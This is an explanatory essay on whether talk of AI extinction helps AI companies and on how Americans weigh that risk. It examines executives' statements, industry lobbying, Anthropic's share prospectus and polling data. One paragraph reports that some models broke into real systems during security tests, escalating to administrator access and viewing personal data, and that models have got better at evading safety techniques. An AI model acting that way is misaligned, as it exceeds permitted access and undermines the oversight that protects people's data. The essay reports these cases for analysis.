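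Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies benefit from talk of extinction more through politics than through sales. In his view, their executives talk up a future catastrophe to weaken regulation of the products they sell now. Kayser-Bril, who is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear power companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe, whereas AI executives emphasise it.

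Historians know much of what the tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. Kayser-Bril cites no such papers from an AI company. He says AI executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in 2023, but thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

When Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread in September 2026, Tenbarge called such proclamations a "tried-and-true way" to build market hype and steer regulation. Some of her Instagram followers had told her they didn't see what an industry could gain by saying it was working towards human extinction. Marcus answers this without accusing anyone of lying. He blames the campaigners, who he thinks have helped the companies they fear. In his view, a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture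 capitalists "toss in billions more" every time people scream that AI will kill us all.

### What each accusation would need

To show that executives don't believe their own warnings, a critic would need evidence of what they say or do in private. An email in which a chief executive dismissed the risk of extinction would be strong evidence.

Executives could also believe the warnings and profit from them. A critic who says they do would need to show that the warnings were profitable and that the executives knew it. A critic who also claims that the profit affected what they said would need evidence that someone timed or worded the warnings to help the company, such as a marketing plan built around them.

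Marcus's accusation, like Serazio's, doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It is true if the warnings bring AI companies money they would not otherwise have received, even if every warning came from campaigners who want those companies closed.

Critics often treat evidence for one of these accusations as evidence for another. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak may be both sincere and right, even though he will earn money from the repair. His profit is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show that he is lying.

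### Do the executives believe it?

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell then, and co-founded OpenAI months later. After ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, he sounded calmer. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 about the coming age of AI did not mention extinction.

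Altman may have been sincere and become more guarded once he had investors, lawyers and regulators. Or he may have used fear to attract money and staff, then dropped it once he no longer needed it. In September 2026 he changed his tone again. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, Altman agreed and hinted at a pact between the leading companies, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026). That seems odd if he had dropped the subject because it was bad for business. But *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) mentions that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a determined cynic could attribute this change to self-interest too.

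The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's chips train most large models, and the company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. If extinction talk were good for the AI business in general, these men would have had good reason to join in.

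Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought talk of extinction was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is a rare account of an executive's private view of the commercial effect of extinction talk, and it goes against the critics' view.

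The record of the big companies counts against the idea that the whole industry promotes fear of extinction, but it leaves open whether start-ups such as OpenAI or Anthropic once gained from that fear. Microsoft and Amazon already had profitable products in 2023 and had more to lose from new rules than from being ignored. A young company that needs billions of dollars before it earns anything has a stronger reason to make its work sound momentous.

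Coxon wrote in his post that people building AI believe it could kill us all, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, although he has heard the same people express fear. Several current and former Anthropic employees backed the warning within a day, as Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Evan Hubinger, who gave the "above 10%" estimate, was the most explicit, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Amodei told CNN that he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026).

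Hubinger's statement is the hardest of these to read as an advertisement. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, yet he is in charge of making its models safe and told 37 million viewers that the most important problem had no solution. Amodei's statement is weaker evidence, because a chief executive who contradicted Coxon might have looked reckless. Marcus rejects nearly everything these people predict but accepts that at least some of them believe it.

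In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 through sensational social media accounts. A businessman who wanted to spread as much fear as possible would be unlikely to write this, but one who wanted to appear reasonable might. Ng also lists playing the saviour among the incentives for talking about extinction.

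### Newport's dilemma

Newport thinks the companies are in the wrong whatever they believe. If they think their products could destroy humanity, he argues, they must stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't think so, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The companies reply that leaving the race would make things worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone dies if a careful company leaves. If the company stays, it might develop safety methods that others adopt and so cut the chance to 18%. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 160 million lives on average, an excellent reason to stay. But if its presence makes competitors hurry and raises the chance to 22%, staying causes 160 million more deaths on average, and Newport is right that the company should stop.

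Nobody can estimate one company's effect on the risk to within two percentage points. But people can sincerely think that staying helps, even if it pays them well. Newport leaves out this possibility when he presents stopping and cynicism as the only options.

One of Newport's readers made a related point in the comments. Fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, the reader wrote, but they hid this and kept selling. People can therefore believe a product is dangerous and still make it for money, which is discreditable but different from inventing the danger. Another reader replied that AI companies, unlike oil companies, announce the danger. This is awkward for both Newport and his critics, because an industry that expected the announcement to reduce its profits would presumably have hidden the danger too.

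Anthropic's conduct is consistent with believing that only the leading companies can influence the AI race, but also with mainly wanting to win it. In a sample week in July 2026, the company devoted roughly 6% of its research computing to safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down.

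### The campaign against "doomers"

Part of the industry pays to oppose the warnings. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by more than $100 million. One of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" calls, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that its founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York.

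Some of the opposition was less open. According to the newsletter Obsolete, an investigation connected Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with the network, to two accounts on X. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as someone on the opposite side. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, it answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, was among those who blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers".

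David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has gone furthest. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said a few billionaires had funded with more than $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The total came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups. After Coxon's thread, Sacks spoke of a "fear-mongering playbook", and Trump called AI executives' requests for federal regulation a "hoax", as Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

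Some of the AI industry's richest backers have spent millions on a campaign to silence talk of extinction. They would not do this if they thought the talk was selling their product, so the campaign is good evidence that they expect the talk to cost them money. However, the campaign is mainly against regulation. An investor could enjoy hearing that AI is powerful enough to end the world and still pay to defeat anyone who concludes that the government should control it.

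The industry is also divided. Anthropic backs a rival political group, Public First, which gave another $3 million in October 2026 to support Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long campaigned for AI safety laws. Anthropic may be trying to burden its competitors, as Ng would predict, or it may be acting on its beliefs. OpenAI is divided internally. Its president, Brockman, helped to fund the attack on "doomers" while its chief executive was agreeing that the industry should slow down. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

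### What Anthropic told its investors

A company risks little if what it says in interviews turns out to be wrong, but American law lets investors sue over false statements or important omissions in a share prospectus. The State of AI draws this contrast for Anthropic, whose warnings about existential risk had for years set it apart from competitors with little downside. In a prospectus, those warnings became legal statements to people deciding whether to buy shares.

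In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The details are more specific than a slogan would be. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it. Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and the company may become less able to measure how well it has aligned them. An AI catastrophe could also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

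Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

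The length of a company's warnings to investors is a poor measure of how much it fears extinction, though journalists emphasised the length of Anthropic's. Its warnings took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250. Axios counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, over four times as many as in Meta's when it first sold shares. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, and nobody expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary matters, such as keeping staff and paying for its enormous computing commitments.

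The law also encourages companies to mention unlikely dangers. A company can usually list a risk that never materialises without getting into trouble, but it is in serious trouble if it leaves out one that does. Anthropic's employees had been discussing extinction in public for weeks, so its lawyers would have been rash to omit the risk even if they thought it was nonsense. The prospectus therefore doesn't show that extinction is likely, or that Amodei meant his estimate of 10% to 25%.

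It is better evidence about what people at Anthropic believe. The statement that the concern exists inside the company is a factual claim that a court could check against emails and testimony. If the fear were only a sales technique, making that claim in a document investors can sue over would be a foolish risk. The specific admissions about failing safety methods also give buyers a reason to pay less.

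The prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic believes the warnings and hopes to profit from acting on them. In their letter to investors, the founders say they set up the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", which makes the danger part of their case for buying its shares. The company also says that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But it calls the returns on its safety spending unclear, and it lists safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation among the risks to its business.

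### Do the warnings bring in money?

Marcus gives no figures for his claim that investors respond to warnings by investing billions more. Newport, Ng and Kayser-Bril don't measure the effect of warnings on investment, sales or regulation either. Marcus's claim is plausible. Warnings and investment have both grown enormously, but this is weak evidence for the claim because progress in AI could cause both.

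Investment in AI can rise along with warnings of extinction even if the warnings don't influence investors, because advances in AI can increase both. Suppose a big advance prompts eight prominent warnings and attracts $10 billion of investment in a quarter, while a quarter without one has two warnings and $4 billion. Quarters with more warnings will then have two and a half times as much investment, even if the warnings have no effect. Measuring their effect would require comparing quarters with similar advances but different numbers of warnings.

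The success of Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The sale raised about $81 billion in November 2026, the most on record, according to the Associated Press. Ninety-three pages of risks didn't frighten investors away, but they were also buying a share of a fast-growing business, and might have paid as much or more without the warnings.

Sacks thinks the warnings have the opposite effect on the public. He cites polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and he blames the gap on "propaganda money". The polling can't show that, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement many of the donors belong to, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not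 what the billionaires talk about. Still, Sacks and Marcus could both be right, since a warning might put off customers and voters while impressing venture capitalists. The companies seem to prefer reassurance in their advertisements, if the commercials Serazio describes, about book clubs and fan letters, are typical.

The political effect is just as uncertain. Kayser-Bril points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 extinction statement in September of that year and praised American companies' voluntary rules, then pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Ordinary lobbying, rather than extinction talk, could explain that push. Ng, by contrast, expects extinction talk to produce heavier rules, which big companies can afford and small ones can't. If lighter and heavier regulation both count as success for the companies, no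 outcome could be evidence against the theory. In the United States, Hashim and Irwin attribute voters' demand for regulation to the year's incidents with rogue AI and the backlash that followed, and describe the industry's attempt to prevent regulation as failing.

It has become easier to test the effect on investors since Anthropic's shares began trading. Economists do this with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return they would otherwise have expected:

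abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the market rises 1% on the day of a prominent warning and Anthropic's shares rise 4%, the abnormal return is 4% minus 1.5%, or 2.5%.

One such day would mean little, because a volatile share may easily move 5% for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 25 separate warnings would shrink the typical random movement to about 1%, since it falls with the square root of the number of events, so an average gain of 2.5% would be hard to attribute to chance. The warnings would have to come on days without a new model or an AI accident, which would be hard to ensure. The result would also cover only stock market investors, whereas Marcus's claim is mostly about the venture capitalists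 who provided the money in the decade before.

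## How does the public weigh the risk of extinction?

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put the subject in the news. Across these polls and others from the previous three years, the share of people who take the danger seriously ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

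### The September polls

Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, reports that another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, which leaves about 15% who gave no answer.

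If the 17% meant their answers literally, one American in six holds a view close to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field. Some of them probably do agree with him, but others may have meant only that they were almost certain a risk exists.

Landymore (2026) covered the same result for Futurism in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The majority in that headline includes people who called the risk moderate, and without them the figure is 37%. A person can also think a risk is large without being terrified of it. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans that spring how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many words as they liked. 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

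The highest September figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the 30th. It reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction is about systems that pursue their own goals, so the 73% who were concerned include many people whose main worry is a different one. The two worries overlap, since somebody could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.

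CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want companies to slow down rather than stop. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

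People outside the United States are also uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of people around the world, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 42% were equally concerned and excited (Tech Brew, 2025). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain. But both sources are about AI in general, and a person can dislike chatbots in schools without expecting AI to cause deaths.

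### One question asked since 2023

Finding out whether worry about extinction has grown requires asking the same question repeatedly. YouGov does this, asking people how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov first asked American adults how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction in early April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Of the 20,810 people surveyed, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Critics on social media suspected that earlier questions had influenced the answers. YouGov had already asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had mentioned an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity".

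YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people later that month with a redesigned questionnaire. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the open letter later. It let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and asked only the others how concerned they were. It also listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totalling 46%. Only 10% said it was impossible.

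The total later fell to 37% in March 2025 and rose to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). By the start of April 2026 it was 45%, in the same YouGov poll that asked about feelings.

Some of this movement is noise. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the March poll had a similar one, the margin on the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 37% to 43% only just exceeds that, and the rise from 43% to 45% is well within it. The earlier fall of nine points looks like a real change. These margins cover only random sampling error. YouGov surveys online volunteers and weights them to resemble the population, but the margins don't account for any ways in which volunteers differ from everyone else.

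The share of Americans who said they were concerned about extinction was almost the same at the end of three years as at the start, although AI changed enormously in that time. People may have formed a reasonable view early and seen no reason to revise it, or their answers may have little to do with what AI systems can do.

### From "could" to "likely"

In a YouGov survey of registered voters in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to a report by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023). Four months earlier, YouGov had found 46% concerned. Nearly anyone can agree with the August wording, however, because it requires only that AI could someday be a threat.

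At the other end, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The table lists these results in order and adds one from an October 2025 poll for Yahoo.

| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
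| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2026 | 45% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |

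The figures don't rise with the date, and the highest is the oldest. They rise mostly as the claim gets weaker.

Different questions can produce differences this large even when people's opinions are the same. Suppose 100 people are in five groups of 20, and the groups put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. If a pollster asks whether extinction is possible, 80 people say yes. If people become concerned at about 5%, 60 say they are concerned. Only 20 say extinction is likely. An editor could report these opinions as four in five people thinking AI could end humanity, or as four in five thinking it is unlikely to.

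Asking people for a number would help only somewhat, because a headline could accurately report either the average or the median. The average probability in this imaginary group is about 17%, because the 20 gloomiest people pull it up. The median, the figure given by the person in the middle, is 5%.

Weaker claims explain only some of the differences in the table. Two rows use the word "likely", yet one result is almost twice the other. The higher figure, 53%, comes from YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October (results listed by Android Central). Its phrase "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and a respondent could take it to mean ruined lives or a broken society. Offering "somewhat likely" as an answer also makes it easier to say yes.

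The Yahoo figures also show signs of agreement bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a question suggests. Majorities thought it likely that AI would do any intellectual task a human can (64%), that humans would lose control of it (63%), that it would help to cure cancer and stop climate change (60%) and that it would destroy humanity (53%). If the same people answered the last two questions, at least 13% of them must have called both outcomes likely. Those answers are compatible, because AI could cure cancer before destroying humanity. But since a majority agreed with every prediction, some respondents were probably just going along with the questions.

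YouGov's second poll in April 2023 suggests that people express concern easily. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list. Before the poll named any causes, 43% were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, and YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland.

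The "not sure" option also affects the results. In April 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose it, while almost everyone gave Quinnipiac an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, YouGov's figure rises from 45% to about 54%, and the gap between the two pollsters shrinks from 28 points to about 20.

Other details of a survey question make less difference than critics tend to expect. When YouGov asked in 2023 about a six-month pause in some AI development, it randomly gave people one of three wordings. Support for a pause was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the open letter's warnings, and 60% when it included both the warnings and a reply from critics. Answers seem to depend more on which event people have to judge and how sure of it they have to be.

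Conditions in the wording therefore matter. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that also pays for videos about AI risk, has published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults. About half of them said significant harm from advanced AI was very likely *without proper safeguards*. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree without being worried. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) was worded more fairly. It asked people in Britain, two days after Coxon's thread, whether the prospect was realistic or unrealistic, so the question included an answer for sceptics.

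### Who doubts the risk

Outright sceptics are a small minority. In September, 7% of Americans told Public First that there was no risk, and 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all. In April, 16% told YouGov the same. Including mild doubters raises these shares to 22%, 25% and 38% respectively.

Even the 22% includes people specialists wouldn't call sceptics. Someone who calls the risk "small" might mean one in a million or one in fifty, and most engineers would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing.

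Older people are less concerned that AI will end humanity. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over. YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war, so older people weren't less worried about every threat. They had lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades and may have found a chatbot less threatening by comparison.

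More recent surveys about AI in general show the same pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States within ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), published in August from a survey in late June, reports that young adults' concern is still rising and links it to jobs. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and that the change was greatest among the young.

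Men are less worried about AI than women. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 50% of women and 40% of men expected its effects on society to be negative, and 27% of women and 19% of men said they were scared. These answers are about AI as a whole, so they suggest but don't prove that more men than women doubt the risk of extinction.

Surveys give seemingly conflicting evidence about whether people who use AI are more worried about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. But in the Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, against 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Perhaps the early users were mostly young, and young people worry more. Or the two results may be compatible, because someone who relies on AI every day has good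 reason to think it both useful and powerful. Only the 2023 question was about extinction, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

For a long time, political views made almost no difference to how much people worried about AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Travis M.'s October 2025 study of 16 worries about AI, for the website Clearer Thinking, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking when Americans were divided on almost everything else.

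By September 2026 YouGov's figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. The liberal figure had gone from three points below the conservative one to 17 points above it, while the conservative figure had not changed.

Other pollsters found gaps of different sizes. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered all risks, including those to jobs and the environment, on which the parties already disagreed. The smaller gap in the Politico poll is probably closer to the real gap on extinction, although it compares the two candidates'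 voters rather than liberals and conservatives.

Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans existed before Coxon resigned. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 Americans that began in February 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology", which was not named, would end the human race.

Trump has played down the danger and argued against slowing AI, which gives his supporters a reason to doubt the danger and his opponents a reason to take it seriously. Differences in AI use may also play a part. In March, 28% of very conservative Americans told YouGov (2026) that they used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal Americans, and regular users tend to view AI more favourably.

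The choice of messenger is a third possibility. Engagious (2026), a research firm testing political messages about AI, told people they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The research was reported before the September news, so conservatives' doubts about these men can't be a reaction to that news.

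This divergence is harder to explain if public concern follows the evidence. Liberals and conservatives could read about the same AI systems and the same accidents, but only liberals became more worried. That is roughly what one would expect if opinions on AI were becoming the sort of badge of group membership that Neil Van Leeuwen describes. Conservatives' steadiness could be such a badge as easily as liberals' alarm.

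So far the split has had less effect on people's views on policy. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that companies should pause its development, while 31% wanted them to carry on. Even among Trump voters, 44% favoured a pause. Ortutay and Sanders also report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

### Do people trust the ones who warn them?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% said not much, and only 3% said a lot.

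Despite this suspicion, most people don't dismiss the warnings as advertising, an accusation popular among writers on technology. When Public First asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity, about half of respondents thought the leaders believed it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

People can believe that AI executives are sincere about the dangers of AI and still distrust them. Those who think executives fear their own products but are building them anyway have a reason to trust them less. This belief would also explain why 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

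### Why a worried public ranks the risk so low

Fewer people are very concerned about AI causing human extinction than about any of fifteen other possible harms YouGov asked about in April 2026. Each respondent saw ten of the fifteen. Misleading deepfakes ranked highest, with 63% very concerned. The share was 57% for less human oversight of decisions, 56% for political propaganda and 54% for the loss of personal privacy. The reinforcement of social biases ranked lowest, at 37%. YouGov asked about the end of the human race in a separate question, and 18% were very concerned.

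Extinction also came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of worries about AI. In the Clearer Thinking study, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

In an April 2023 poll, AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and a little ahead of an act of God (42%).

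AI ranks low among political issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Both polls measured something close to salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind. A stricter test would be to ask people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, because a list of issues reminds people that AI is one.

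In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. About 4% of all voters ranked AI as a top issue without thinking extinction likely, which is roughly one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Both fractions are uncertain because the percentages are rounded.

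The headline on that poll says these voters "don't care", but there are more charitable explanations. People who can name only two top issues have to leave out others they care about a great deal. In the Yahoo poll, 71% of Americans were concerned about being able to afford groceries, and they are reminded of it every time they shop. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI also have little reason to choose a candidate because of it. And many of those who say "likely" have probably never thought about the subject before, so they won't have adjusted their other political views to fit that answer.

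Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people as long as they see no effect on their own lives. He compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans, and opinion collapsed only after it happened.

Opposition to data centres fits his account. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans who opposed building new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, going from 42% to 40%.

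### Before and after the thread

The September polls took place during a wave of news coverage. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon's thread. People who answer a survey quickly tend to rely on whatever they heard last, so a poll taken then may reflect the news as much as their settled opinions.

Measuring how much the news changed public opinion would require asking the same question before and after 8 September. YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September don't show a surge of fear, because the questions were too different to compare. Blue Rose found in January that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, and the Associated Press poll found 64% in October. The wording of those two questions is similar, but two pollsters using different methods can easily get results seven points apart on the same day.

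The closest match is a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after Coxon's thread. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, after the thread, 53% said so. The thread seems not to have changed people's view of AI in their own lives.

That doesn't rule out an effect on views about extinction, since a person can start to fear extinction and still find AI useful. YouGov's figure for liberals may include such an effect. But the 19-point rise among liberals is measured from 2023, and much of it could have happened before the public had heard of Coxon. Pew and Gallup had both found Americans growing warier of AI before September.

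### Shallow concern and make-believe

If talk of AI extinction is mainly entertainment, public concern about it should be broad but shallow. People who enjoy a frightening story without really believing it will tell a pollster who asks that they are worried, but forget about it when they vote.

But concern about remote dangers is usually shallow. Two-thirds of Americans said in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Few of them probably acted on that concern in any given week, but this doesn't mean they think the danger is imaginary. Shallow concern about AI is therefore poor evidence that talk of extinction is mainly entertainment, because the concern would be shallow either way.

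Support for strict AI rules doesn't prove that the public takes the risk of extinction seriously. Sputnik reports that in the Politico poll, 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would take risks to stay in the lead. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose safety in a survey, and Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Someone who wants a kill switch in every AI system may be thinking of her job or her children's phones.

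A better clue is whether opinions last. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people about AI's impact on the country in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. People who made up their answers on the spot would be much less consistent. The question was about AI in general, though, and opinions about extinction could be less stable.

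The most useful poll on extinction itself may be the one YouGov ran at the end of March 2026, when the subject had gone quiet. It found 45% of respondents concerned, one point below April 2023, when the story was new. If concern depended on the thrill of a story in circulation, it should have faded along with the story. People evidently did not need a viral thread to feel concerned, though the question itself may have brought the fear back to mind.

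## How do experts weigh the risk, and do they differ from the public?

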